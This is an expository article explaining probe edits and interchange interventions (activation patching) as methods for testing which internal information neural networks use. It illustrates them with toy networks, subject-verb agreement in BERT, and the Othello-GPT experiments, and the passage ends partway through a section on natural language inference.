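# Probe edits and interchange interventions: two ways to test what a neural network uses

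## What it means to change a model's internal state

Probe edits and interchange interventions are two methods for finding out what information inside a neural network affects its output. In both, the experimenter stops the network's computation partway, changes some of the numbers in it and lets it finish. In a probe edit, the experimenter changes the numbers until a separately trained classifier, the probe, outputs a chosen value. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter copies the new numbers from a run of the same network on a second input. Researchers developed both methods largely on language models, networks that assign probabilities to words given the surrounding text, and drew many of the test cases from English grammar.

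One such case is the pair "The author near the senators is" and "The authors near the senators are", which comes from *CausalGym* by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), a benchmark for methods that look for causally effective features in language models. The verb has to agree with "author" or "authors", not with the nearer noun, "senators". Before the verb, the two sentences differ only in the final "s" of "authors". A model that gives "is" the higher probability in the first case and "are" in the second must therefore carry information about that letter from the second word to the point where it predicts the verb. The property under test is the grammatical number of the subject, which can be singular or plural.

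### States, sites and resumed runs

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. Part of what it adds comes from other positions through a mechanism called attention, which is how information about "author" can reach the position of "senators". After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The whole computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

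A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A *state* is the vector of activations at one layer and one position. A *site* is where an experimenter reads or changes a state, and it can be a single layer and position or a set of these pairs. If every word is one token, a 12-layer network that processes "The author near the senators" has 60 single sites, one for each of the five words at each of the 12 layers.

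To change a state, the experimenter runs the network up to some layer and replaces the vector at the chosen position with another. The forward pass then continues from the next layer with the altered vector, as Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* The earlier layers do not run again, and the network's weights stay the same. Other positions keep their original states at the layer of the change and can change only from the next layer on, once attention has spread the alteration. The choice of layer and position therefore limits what an experiment can find. For example, a change at "author" after the last layer cannot affect the verb, because no layer remains to carry it to the final position.

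The outcome is a comparison of two predictions. For the sentence pair, a natural scale is the log odds of "are" over "is", the natural logarithm of the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is". The *effect* of an intervention is the change in this quantity:

effect = ln [p′(are) / p′(is)] − ln [p(are) / p(is)]

Here p is the prediction of the undisturbed run and p′ is the prediction after the change. An effect of zero means the balance between the two verbs did not change. A large positive effect on the singular sentence means the network now behaves more as it would with a plural subject. Arora and colleagues use the same measure.

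### Decodable does not mean used

A probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a property from states. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher collects sentences whose subjects are labeled singular or plural, runs the network on them, and records the state at one site for each sentence. The researcher trains the probe on most of these states and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts grammatical number well above chance on the test states, the property is *decodable* at that site.

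The network does not necessarily use the information that the probe decodes. A network with only two activations, a and b, at the site of interest illustrates this. Its state (a, b) is (−1, −2) for a singular subject and (1, 2) for a plural subject. The later layers compute a single number from the state, 4a, which is the log odds of "are" over "is".

For the singular sentence the log odds are −4, so "are" gets about 2% of the probability that the two verbs share. For the plural sentence they are 4, and "are" gets about 98%. A probe trained on b alone sorts every sentence correctly, and the gap between the two classes is even wider on b than on a. But if an experimenter changes b from −2 to 2 in the singular run, the log odds stay at −4, whereas changing a from −1 to 1 raises them to 4, an effect of 8. Both a and b encode whether the sentence is singular or plural, but the network uses only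 a. No probe, however accurate, could reveal this difference, because it lies in the later layers and probing does not involve running those layers.

Trained networks also contain unused information of this kind, or at least information that their task did not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of encoders, they selected training data in which the subject was always singular, so the subject's grammatical number could not help with any judgement. Probes still recovered subject number from these encoders with 76 to 80% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%. Accuracy was 77 to 82% for encoders trained on an equally large sample in which number varied.

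Much of this information came from the word vectors, which another system had already learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the word vectors from random values, accuracy on the all-singular data fell to between 67 and 71%, still clearly above chance. That data probably included some plural subjects, because the automatic labels for subject number agreed with an existing set of labels only 88% of the time. A second experiment does not have this weakness. Its task was to compare the first letters of two artificial strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes could identify which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance.

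These experiments establish that a network can encode a property without needing it. They don't quite show that the trained network ignores the property, since an encoder could still have inherited a response to subject number from its word vectors. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers have to change the network's internal state and look at the output.

The probe may also have learned the property itself instead of finding it in the state. A flexible classifier with enough labelled examples can memorise which words are plural. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews controls for this, such as training the same probe on shuffled labels to see how well it does by memorisation alone. These controls make it more credible that the information is in the state, but they don't show whether any later computation depends on it.

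### From reading states to changing them, 2018 to 2021

The first step from probes to interventions came from work on the phenomenon in the sentence pair. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. They had found that when the network chose the wrong verb form, probes often could not recover the correct grammatical number even near the subject, long before the verb. So they stopped the run just after the subject, had a probe predict the verb's number, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. Then they let the network process the rest of the sentence.

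The share of sentences with the correct verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a gain of only three sentences in a set of 41. A companion set of 369 grammatical but meaningless sentences gives better evidence. Accuracy there rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or 18 more sentences correct. Probes at later words also continued to do better after the edit, which suggests that the network had incorporated the altered information and carried it forward. This early probe edit was cautious because it always nudged the network toward the correct answer.

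Two groups introduced interventions that use a second input in 2020. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from medical statistics that separates a drug's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate, such as a headache that leads patients to take aspirin. In their worked example, a language model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than with "he", and the preference reverses when "man" replaces "nurse". To find which components cause the difference, they kept "nurse" in the input and set a single neuron to the value it takes when the input contains "man". Any resulting shift toward "he" had to pass through that neuron.

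In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) replaced entire vectors, a procedure they called an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the model on a *base input* and replaces activations in that run with activations from a run on a *source input*. Others call this activation patching. Geiger and his colleagues turned to it because probes had done little to narrow down where BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words and that they had trained further on an inference task, stores the relation between two words such as "elms" and "trees". Probes decoded the relation with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 sites they examined.

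Also in 2020, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tried deletion, in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on BERT's states, removed the direction it relied on, trained another, and repeated this until no probe could beat the simplest guess. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Two properties with similar probe scores came apart completely:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest value | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
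|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The scores here were high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input. With the word hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%. This loss is small and concerns only the last state before the output. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, so "not used" here has to mean "not used from this site onward".

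Deletion shows whether predictions suffer when a property is missing, but not whether they follow the property's value, for example whether a state that encodes "plural" leads to "are". Two papers from 2021 therefore went back to setting a value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, changed how BERT's states encoded whether a word was inside a relative clause ("that the editor met"), aiming to leave the rest of the state intact. BERT's choice of verb form shifted as English grammar requires. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) took sentences with two possible parses and edited the states until a probe's output matched one parse or the other. Edits made with a probe for the distance between words in the parse tree shifted the predicted words in the expected direction, but edits made with a probe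 for a word's depth in the tree did not do so consistently, so a probe edit may fail because of the probe used.

### Two separate choices

Probe edits and interchange interventions each combine two decisions that an experimenter can make separately, though people often treat them as rival techniques.

An experimenter can change the whole state vector or only its component along some direction, which is a particular weighting of the activations. In the two-number network, changing a and leaving b alone is a change along the direction (1, 0). The direction can come from a probe, whose weights point from singular states toward plural ones, or from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which direction to swap by testing how swaps affect the network's outputs.

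The other decision is where the new value comes from. A target label such as "plural" specifies only which side of the probe's boundary the state should end up on. Both a = 0.1 and a = 50 satisfy it, so the experimenter has to decide how far to go. A source input determines the amount, because the network computed a = 1 when it processed "The authors near the senators". But this approach requires a second input for which the property is known. Canby and colleagues consider it an advantage of probe-based methods that they don't need matched pairs of sentences.

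| Part of the state that changes | Origin of the new value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from a probe | Target label | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| Direction from a probe | Source input | Arora and colleagues, linear probe |
| Whole state | Source input | Geiger and colleagues |
| Direction learned by DAS | Source input | Arora and colleagues, DAS |

The usual contrast between the two methods leaves out the case in the second row. Arora and colleagues train an ordinary probe, use its weights as the direction, and replace the component along that direction with its value from the source run. This procedure is an interchange intervention, even though a probe determines which component is interchanged.

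Some combinations are more natural than others. A label such as "plural" does not determine a whole state, because thousands of different sentences have plural subjects and each produces its own vector. But an experimenter can find a direction with DAS and then set the component along it to a fixed "plural" value.

If a probe edit with a target label leaves the verb unchanged, but a whole-state swap at the same site turns "is" into "are", there are two possible explanations. The probe's direction may have missed what the network uses, or the edit may not have moved the state far enough. Comparing these two experiments alone doesn't show which is right, because they differ both in what part of the state they change and in where the new value comes from. The experiment in the second row uses the probe's direction and the source's value, so it differs from each of the other two in only one of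 these ways.

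## Setting a property to a chosen value through a probe

A probe edit runs a trained probe in reverse. During training, the states stay fixed and the probe's weights change until its output matches the labels. During an edit, the weights stay fixed and the experimenter changes the state until the probe outputs the chosen value. To find out whether a language model uses the subject's grammatical number when it chooses between "is" and "are", an experimenter would go through these steps:

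1. Collect sentences with singular and plural subjects and label them. The two groups should differ in as little else as possible, because the probe will also pick up anything that goes along with grammatical number.
2. Choose a site. The edit can only work after the network has computed the property and before it has finished using it. Nobody knows these points in advance, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their experiment at every layer.
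3. Train the probe on states from that site and test it on states from other sentences. If it does no better than chance, its weights give no useful direction for an edit.
4. Choose the kind of edit. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so the experimenter can reflect the state across the boundary between the two classes or add a vector that points toward the target class. A nonlinear probe has no single direction, and the edit has to follow its gradient.
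5. Choose the size of the edit.
6. Run the network on a test sentence up to the site, replace the state, and let the run continue.
7. Measure the effect on the log odds of "are" over "is". Then repeat the edit along random directions, and on sentences where the property should make no difference.

Most of the difficulty lies in steps 4 and 5.

### Two accurate probes, two different results

The two-number network from the previous section shows why the choice of probe matters. Its state (a, b) is (−1, −2) for the singular sentence and (1, 2) for the plural one, and its later layers compute the log odds as 4a. Take a linear probe whose weights form a vector w of length 1. Its score for a state h is w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, and it outputs "plural" when the score is positive. A reflection reverses the sign of the score and leaves the rest of the state alone:

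h′ = h − 2(w·h)w

A probe that reads only b has w = (0, 1). Its score for the singular state is −2, so the reflection adds 4 to b and produces (−1, 2). The probe now outputs "plural", but the log odds stay at −4, so the effect is zero.

A probe along (1, 2) has w = (0.45, 0.89) after scaling to length 1. The singular state lies on this line, and the reflection moves it to (1, 2), the state of the real plural sentence. The log odds rise to +4, an effect of 8.

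Both probes classify every sentence correctly, and each edit changes its probe's output as intended. An experimenter who trained only the b probe would have found no effect on the network's behavior and might have wrongly concluded that the network ignores grammatical number.

### AlterRep

In a real network, a property can be decodable along many directions, and reflecting the state along one of them doesn't change it along the others. Ravfogel and colleagues designed their method, AlterRep, to handle several directions together. They find these directions with the repeated probing that Elazar and colleagues used for deletion, but stop after a fixed number of rounds, m. This gives m directions, w₁ to wₘ, all at right angles to one another.

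These directions split any state into a part that the probes read and a remainder, hₙ, that none of them reads:

h = hₙ + (w₁·h)w₁ + … + (wₘ·h)wₘ

AlterRep keeps the remainder and gives every other component the sign of the target class. It also multiplies these components by a scaling factor, α. Written with absolute values, the two possible edits are:

h⁺ = hₙ + α(|w₁·h|w₁ + … + |wₘ·h|wₘ)

h⁻ = hₙ − α(|w₁·h|w₁ + … + |wₘ·h|wₘ)

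After the positive edit, all m probes output the positive class. The remainder and the other directions are at right angles to wⱼ, so they contribute nothing to probe j's score, wⱼ·h⁺. The score is therefore α|wⱼ·h|, which is positive unless the original score was exactly zero. By the same argument, the negative edit changes the score to −α|wⱼ·h|, so all m probes output the negative class, with the same exception.

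With α = 1, AlterRep reflects the components that are on the wrong side and leaves the rest unchanged, so a state that all the probes already place in the target class does not change. A larger α also amplifies components that already have the right sign. In the two-number network, α = 4 with the probe along (1, 2) turns (−1, −2) into (4, 8), which gives log odds of 16.

Each round finds a direction with a weaker link to the property than the last, so using too few directions (a small m) may miss some of the encoding, while using too many includes unrelated information. With m = 768, the directions would span the whole state of the standard BERT model and leave no remainder to preserve. Ravfogel and colleagues used m = 8 and α = 4.

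### Relative clauses and verb agreement in BERT

The AlterRep experiments used sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". The words "the officers love" form a relative clause. The verb "is" falls outside that clause, so it must agree with "skater", whereas a verb inside the clause would have to agree with "officers". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, editing its hidden state at the verb's position to encode "inside the clause" should raise the probability of "are".

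The edit therefore targets a different property from the one that appears in the output. An edit that wrote "plural" into the state would also produce "are". To rule this out, Ravfogel and colleagues put all the verbs in the probes' training sentences in the past tense, which usually has the same form for singular and plural subjects. They also made sure that the same words occurred inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The training data had 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, and two more sets of sentences without relative clauses.

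They tested 1,750 sentences per construction, hiding the verb in each. They edited the state at the hidden verb, one layer at a time, and measured the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, this error probability was about 8% before any edit. The table gives the largest changes for BERT-base, the standard 12-layer version.

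| Sentences | Edit toward | Largest change in error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns differ in number | Inside the clause | +14 points (layer 7) |
| Nouns differ in number | Outside the clause | −2 points (layer 6) |
| Nouns differ, and BERT first preferred the wrong verb | Outside the clause | −16 points (layer 6) |
| Nouns match in number, or no relative clause | Either | No significant change |

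The main result is the 14-point rise, which is in the direction that grammar predicts. The sentences in the last row show that the edit did not disturb agreement in general. Ten sets of eight random directions produced at most very small changes, in no predicted pattern. But the rise was from 8% to about 22%, so BERT still clearly preferred the correct verb on average.

The evidence from the opposite edit is weaker. The fall of 2 points was within the margin of error, which is unsurprising because the original states mostly encoded "outside" already. The fall of 16 points comes from sentences selected because BERT got them wrong, and almost any disturbance could make it get some of them right. Still, the edit reversed BERT's preference in up to 30% of these sentences by changing only a few directions in a state of 768 numbers.

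The edits worked only in the middle layers, 5 to 8, although probes could tell inside from outside with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial word vectors. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, showed the predicted changes in layers 12 to 17. Four smaller versions of BERT were more sensitive to edits in random directions. In three of them, edits toward "inside" at particular layers still raised errors by more than random edits did. The exception was the smallest model, which has two layers.

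Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on sentences with other types, though the effects were smaller. BERT-base therefore seems to represent part of this information in the same way across types. The result also makes it less likely that the probes learned only the wording of one template.

### Following the gradient of a nonlinear probe

Reflection requires a linear probe, but *What if This Modified That?* describes an edit that works with any probe whose output changes smoothly with the state. The experimenter picks a target, such as one of two possible parses of a sentence, and computes the probe's loss, which measures how far its output is from the target. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as each activation changes. The experimenter moves the state a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new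 state, and repeats. In the paper, this process stopped after 5,000 consecutive steps without improvement, and there was no limit on how far the state could move. In a sentence such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the gap can take "was" or "were" depending on the parse. Edits through a three-layer distance probe moved BERT's prediction toward the verb that fits the target parse more effectively than edits through a linear distance probe.

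### Editing a board that the network has never seen

The most detailed test of probe edits uses Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of moves such as "C5, E6", and the network learned to predict legal next moves. It never received the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

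Keeping track of which discs are where would help a network predict legal moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, little better than linear probes on an untrained network. Two-layer nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

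Li and colleagues then edited the states by gradient descent through the nonlinear probe to change the probe's output for one square. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board. If there were N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. A wrong move in place of a right one therefore counts as two errors.

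Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at several layers. In one example, they changed the color of the disc at C4 at a single layer, and the probe's output returned to the original color after the next layer. The edit had altered only the state at the latest move, and later layers still used the unaltered states at earlier moves. They therefore edited the state at one layer, ran the next layer, edited again, and continued to the last layer. Editing five layers this way gave the best results. Starting earlier meant editing states before the network had computed the board state, and starting much later left too few layers for the change to affect the predictions.

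This makes single-layer edits, such as those in BERT, harder to interpret. If an edit at an early layer has no effect, the network may not use the property there, or later layers may have restored the old value from other positions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The same network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered turns and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so color depends on a combination of ownership and turn that a weighted sum cannot compute. Using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised the linear probes' accuracy from at most 75% to as much as 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracies, from 90.8% to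 99.5% depending on the layer.

A linear probe allows a much simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the state at every layer to turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, and added the "empty" direction to erase a disc. Editing too few layers did not change the predictions.

| Edit | Change to the board | Average errors without edit | Average errors after edit |
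|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | One square, board reachable in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | One square, board not reachable in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Added direction, linear probe (Nanda and colleagues) | Disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added direction, linear probe (Nanda and colleagues) | Disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

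These results are much stronger than those for BERT. The edits removed nearly all the errors on a demanding measure. Damage to a state can easily change the relative probabilities of two verbs, but it is very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on a board with one square changed.

The second row is a test that probe edits can carry out and whole-state swaps cannot. No legal game leads to these boards, so there is no source input whose state an experimenter could copy. The network nonetheless predicted the moves that would be legal there. It must have computed them from the separate contents of the squares, since it could not have memorized which moves go with which boards. (Copying only the component for a single square would still be possible, because other games contain that square with the desired disc.)

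In the table, Li and colleagues edited "black" and "white", Nanda and colleagues edited "mine" and "yours", and both got the predicted moves. Once it is clear whose turn it is, each pair of labels determines the other, so changing a disc's color also changes its owner. Li and colleagues' successful edit therefore showed that the network uses information about the disc, but not in what form it stores that information.

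The network does not have to rely on its board representation alone. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation in these late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the representation affects the output even when the network may have another way to find the legal moves.

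### Choosing the size of the edit

A target label does not specify how far to move the state. In the two-number network, suppose the experimenter moves the singular state a distance of 10 along (1, 2). The new state is about (3.5, 6.9), and the log odds are 13.9. The direction is right and the probe outputs "plural", but the effect is 17.9, more than twice the difference of 8 between the real singular and plural sentences. An effect measured this way depends as much on the length of the step as on the network.

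Reflection can still give a state that neither sentence produces. For example, a probe along (1, 1) also classifies both sentences correctly, but reflecting (−1, −2) along its direction gives (2, 1), with log odds of 8 and an effect of 12. Reflection with the probe along (1, 2) gave a real state only because the two real states are mirror images along that line.

To estimate how much the property matters, the most defensible edit size is one based on real inputs. The experimenter can compute the probe's average score on plural sentences and move the singular state until it has that score. This keeps the edited component within its usual range, but it does not make the rest of the state natural.

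Researchers have more often chosen the size of an edit by trying several values and checking for damage. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends for different values of α, but at α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, errors also rose in the control sentences, where clause boundaries should not matter. They suggest that a large α may take the state too far from those that BERT normally computes. The value they used, 4, avoided this problem but still made the edited components four times as large as in the original state. The 14-point rise is therefore good evidence of the direction of the effect but poor evidence of how much BERT relies on clause boundaries in ordinary sentences.

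For gradient edits, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, set a limit of 0.1 in advance on how much any single activation could change. A state of 768 numbers can then move a Euclidean distance of at most 2.8. They chose 0.1 by trial. With a limit of 0.3, even random changes considerably damaged the model's predictions, and with limits below 0.1 the predictions changed on only a few test examples. They criticize edits without any limit, such as those in *What if This Modified That?*, because these may damage the state indiscriminately. In later work, Canby and colleagues measured the trade-off between changing the target property completely and leaving other properties alone.

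Limiting the size of an edit does not specify which other properties to preserve. Li and colleagues tried to specify them directly by penalizing changes in the probe's output for the other 63 squares. The penalty did not clearly help. Average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 across nine penalty strengths, compared with 0.22 without the penalty.

No single edit size is clearly correct, so an experimenter should report the effect at several sizes, along with the effect of random edits of the same sizes. A result that appears only at the largest sizes, or that random edits also produce, is weak evidence that the network uses the property.

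### What the method makes possible, and what it assumes

Probe edits do not need paired inputs, so the sentences used to train the probe and those used in the test can come from different sources, as they did in the BERT experiment. Not needing pairs is also useful for properties that are hard to vary in isolation. Changing "skater" to "skaters" takes one letter, but moving a verb into a relative clause means rewriting the sentence, and any difference in the output could then come from the other changes.

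The experimenter can also choose any value that the probe can output, including combinations of values that no input has. Davies and colleagues see this as a way to predict how a model would behave on unfamiliar inputs, but they warn that for some combinations there may be no state that the later layers would treat as having those values. The unreachable Othello boards show that such states can exist, but that network had to track every square separately, so the result does not guarantee that they exist in a language model.

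Editing through a probe assumes that later layers use the same activations the probe reads, and use them in the same way. Training does not ensure this, because a probe learns whatever separates the labels. When several directions separate them equally well, details such as a penalty on large weights help decide which one the probe learns. The b probe in the two-number network, for example, met every training requirement but failed as a tool for editing.

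A null result is therefore hard to interpret. *What if This Modified That?* tested a version of BERT trained further to answer questions about a text. One question was about the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", in which either the men alone or both groups may be desperate. The probes were accurate, and the edits changed the probes' parse as intended. But the model's answers depended more on which layer the experimenters had edited than on which parse they had chosen. This suggests that the model did not use the parse, but it may instead have used syntactic information in a form that these probes did not read. Ravfogel and colleagues advise similar caution about AlterRep, because its probes are linear and the layers after the edit are not.

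## Swapping in activations from a second input

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter doesn't need to know how the network encodes a property, because the state copied from the source run already has the right form. But the experimenter does have to find suitable pairs of inputs and work out in advance what each swap should do. A full test has these steps:

1. Write down a causal model of the task, a small program that computes the answer through named variables. For the agreement sentences, it could have one variable, NUMBER, which takes its value from the subject. The program outputs "are" if NUMBER is plural and "is" if it is singular.
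2. Choose a site and a variable that the state there might encode.
3. Collect base and source inputs that the network answers correctly. If it gets an unaltered input wrong, the result of a swap is hard to interpret.
4. For each pair, set the chosen variable to its value for the source input, keep everything else from the base input, and compute the causal model's output.
5. Run the network on the source input and record the state at the site. Then run it on the base input, replace the state at the site with the recorded one, and let the run continue.
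6. Compare the network's output with the causal model's prediction.

### Definitions and a worked pair

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network computes x + y and then adds z. The causal model therefore has a variable S = x + y and outputs S + z. The experiment tests whether the state at a site L encodes S.

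If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the network normally outputs 6 and 15. In the causal model, S is 9 for the source input, and using that value in the base computation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter copies the state at L from the source run into the base run. If the network now outputs 12, the swap has succeeded. An output of 6 would mean the swap made no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest that L carries the complete sum.

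In general, let N(b; L ← s) be the network's output for base input b after its state at L has taken the value from source input s. Let C(b; V ← s) be the causal model's output for b when variable V has its value for s. The swap succeeds if

N(b; L ← s) = C(b; V ← s)

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of tested pairs for which this equation holds:

IIA = (number of pairs with a successful swap) / (number of pairs tested)

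Papers count success differently. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports the percentage of successes for a single variable. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a pair counts only if the swaps for every variable in the causal model succeed, which can lower the score but not raise it.

IIA also doesn't measure the size of a change. A swap that raises the log odds of "are" over "is" from −6 to −0.1 counts as a failure, although it removes almost all of the preference for "is". The average effect is therefore worth reporting as well.

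### Choosing the pairs

Many pairs reveal little about whether the network uses a site. Suppose half of the sentences have singular subjects and the experimenter pairs them at random. In half of the pairs, both subjects have the same number, so the causal model predicts no change. A site that the network ignores passes all of these tests and reaches an IIA of 50%. Geiger and colleagues call a pair "impactful" if the predicted output differs from the output for the unaltered base input. The score on impactful pairs shows whether the variable matters. The remaining pairs are useful for checking that a swap leaves the answer unchanged when it should.

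The sentences in a minimal pair, such as those with "author" and "authors", differ in only one property, so any effect of the swap must come from that difference. To see what can happen when the inputs differ in more than one property, we can add a third value, c, to the toy network's state to encode tense. The state is then (a, b, c), and the later layers compute the log odds of "are" over "is" as 4a + 2c. (A real network could learn such a link between tense and verb number from chance patterns in its training text.) The base state is (−1, −2, −1), which gives log odds of −6. The source differs in both number and tense, so its state is (1, 2, 1), which gives log odds of 6.

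Swapping the whole state has an effect of 12. Of this, 8 comes from number and 4 from tense, but the experimenter sees only the total. If the source has the same tense as the base, the swapped-in state is (1, 2, −1), the log odds are 2, and the effect is 8. If no such source exists, the experimenter can balance tense across many pairs. The tense component then contributes 4 in some pairs, −4 in others and 0 where the tenses match, so it averages to zero.

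Minimal pairs cannot show what else a site carries, since everything else is the same in both runs. To find out, the experimenter needs pairs that differ in several variables and a set of answers that tells them apart. Take "Today the author near the senators" as the base input and "Yesterday the authors near the senators" as the source input, and let the network choose among four verbs. Each hypothesis about the swapped state now predicts a different one:

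| What the swapped state carries | Predicted verb |
|---|---|
| Neither number nor tense | is |
| Number only | are |
| Tense only | was |
| Both | were |

Researchers should also choose pairs for which rival causal models predict different outputs. In the addition example, the network might first add x and y, y and z, or x and z. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), these three models predict 4 + 5 + 3, 1 + 5 + 6 and 4 + 2 + 6. All three sums are 12, so a success on this pair supports the models equally. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the predictions are 13 if the site encodes x + y, 16 if it encodes y + z, and 15 if it encodes x + z.

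Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, applied this principle to large language models. Their prompts contained a few solved examples, which determined the answer words, followed by a new case. They hypothesized that a model first works out the answer and then translates it into the required word. In one set of pairs, the source prompt used "true" and "false", and its answer was "true". The base prompt used "cat" for true and "dog" for false, and its answer was "dog". If the swapped-in state carries the answer but not yet the word for it, the output should be "cat", which neither prompt produces without the swap.

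They swapped the state at the last position, one layer at a time. In Google's Gemma-7B, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output at "dog". In layers 18 to 20, nearly all sets of answer words gave the predicted output in at least 70% of cases. From layer 21 on, the output gradually changed to "true", so by then the state carried the source prompt's word as well as its answer. Counting only departures from "dog" would have hidden this difference between the middle and late layers.

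Counting how many answers change can also make a failure look like a partial success. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested whether a multimodal language model passes an intermediate number from one step of a problem to the next. In one pair, the base input's intermediate number was 2, to which it then added 3. The source input's intermediate number was 12, and its final answer was 11. A successful swap would have produced 12 + 3 = 15. Thirteen of the experiment's 384 swaps changed the answer, but none produced the predicted one.

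Scores depend so much on which inputs are paired that results from different sets of pairs are hard to compare. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore assigns each example a fixed second input.

### Why part of the base run has to remain

Swapping the states at every position of a layer always produces the source run's output, because the later layers compute the output only from those states. For n positions, the output is g(h₁, …, hₙ) for some function g. If the experimenter replaces all n states with those from the source run, g receives the same inputs as in that run. This happens in every transformer, trained or untrained, so the result gives no evidence about how the network works.

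The whole-state swap in the toy network has the same problem, because the later layers receive only a, b and c. The swap's effect of 12 is just the difference between the two runs' log odds, 6 − (−6), which the experimenter could have found without changing any activations.

Swapping the state at a single position can be just as uninformative. After the last layer, the state at the final position alone determines the next word, so Tao and colleagues left that layer out. Before the first layer, the two inputs in a minimal pair differ only in the vectors for "author" and "authors", so replacing one with the other has the same effect as retyping the word.

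A swap can test a causal model only if the resulting output must combine information from both runs. In the addition example, the predicted sum of 12 includes a 3 that can come only from the base run. With a minimal pair, only swaps at sites between the changed word and the output are informative. If a swap at "author" changes the verb up to layer 4 but not from layer 5 on, attention has carried the relevant information to other positions by layer 5.

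### A causal model with one variable

Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange interventions in a 2020 study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "The three children are holding flowers" entails "The three children are holding plants". Negation reverses the direction, so "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". The word "not" appeared in 1,202 of the pairs.

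After ordinary training on the task, BERT got only 2.2% of the negated examples right, because it treated them like examples without negation. After further training on some negated examples, it reached 90% on negated examples with new word pairs. This suggests that BERT learned a general rule, and the causal model is one such rule. It has a single variable, the relation between the two differing words, which it returns if there is no negation and reverses if there is.

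The 36 sites covered three positions in each of 12 layers: the two differing words and a special token at the start of the input, from which BERT produces its final answer. Probes decoded the final answer at 32 of these sites and the relation at 34.

Testing every pair of examples at every site would have taken almost 300 million swaps. Geiger and his colleagues therefore tried a random sample at each site and picked the most promising site, the third layer at the differing word in the second sentence. They ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. The four largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members.

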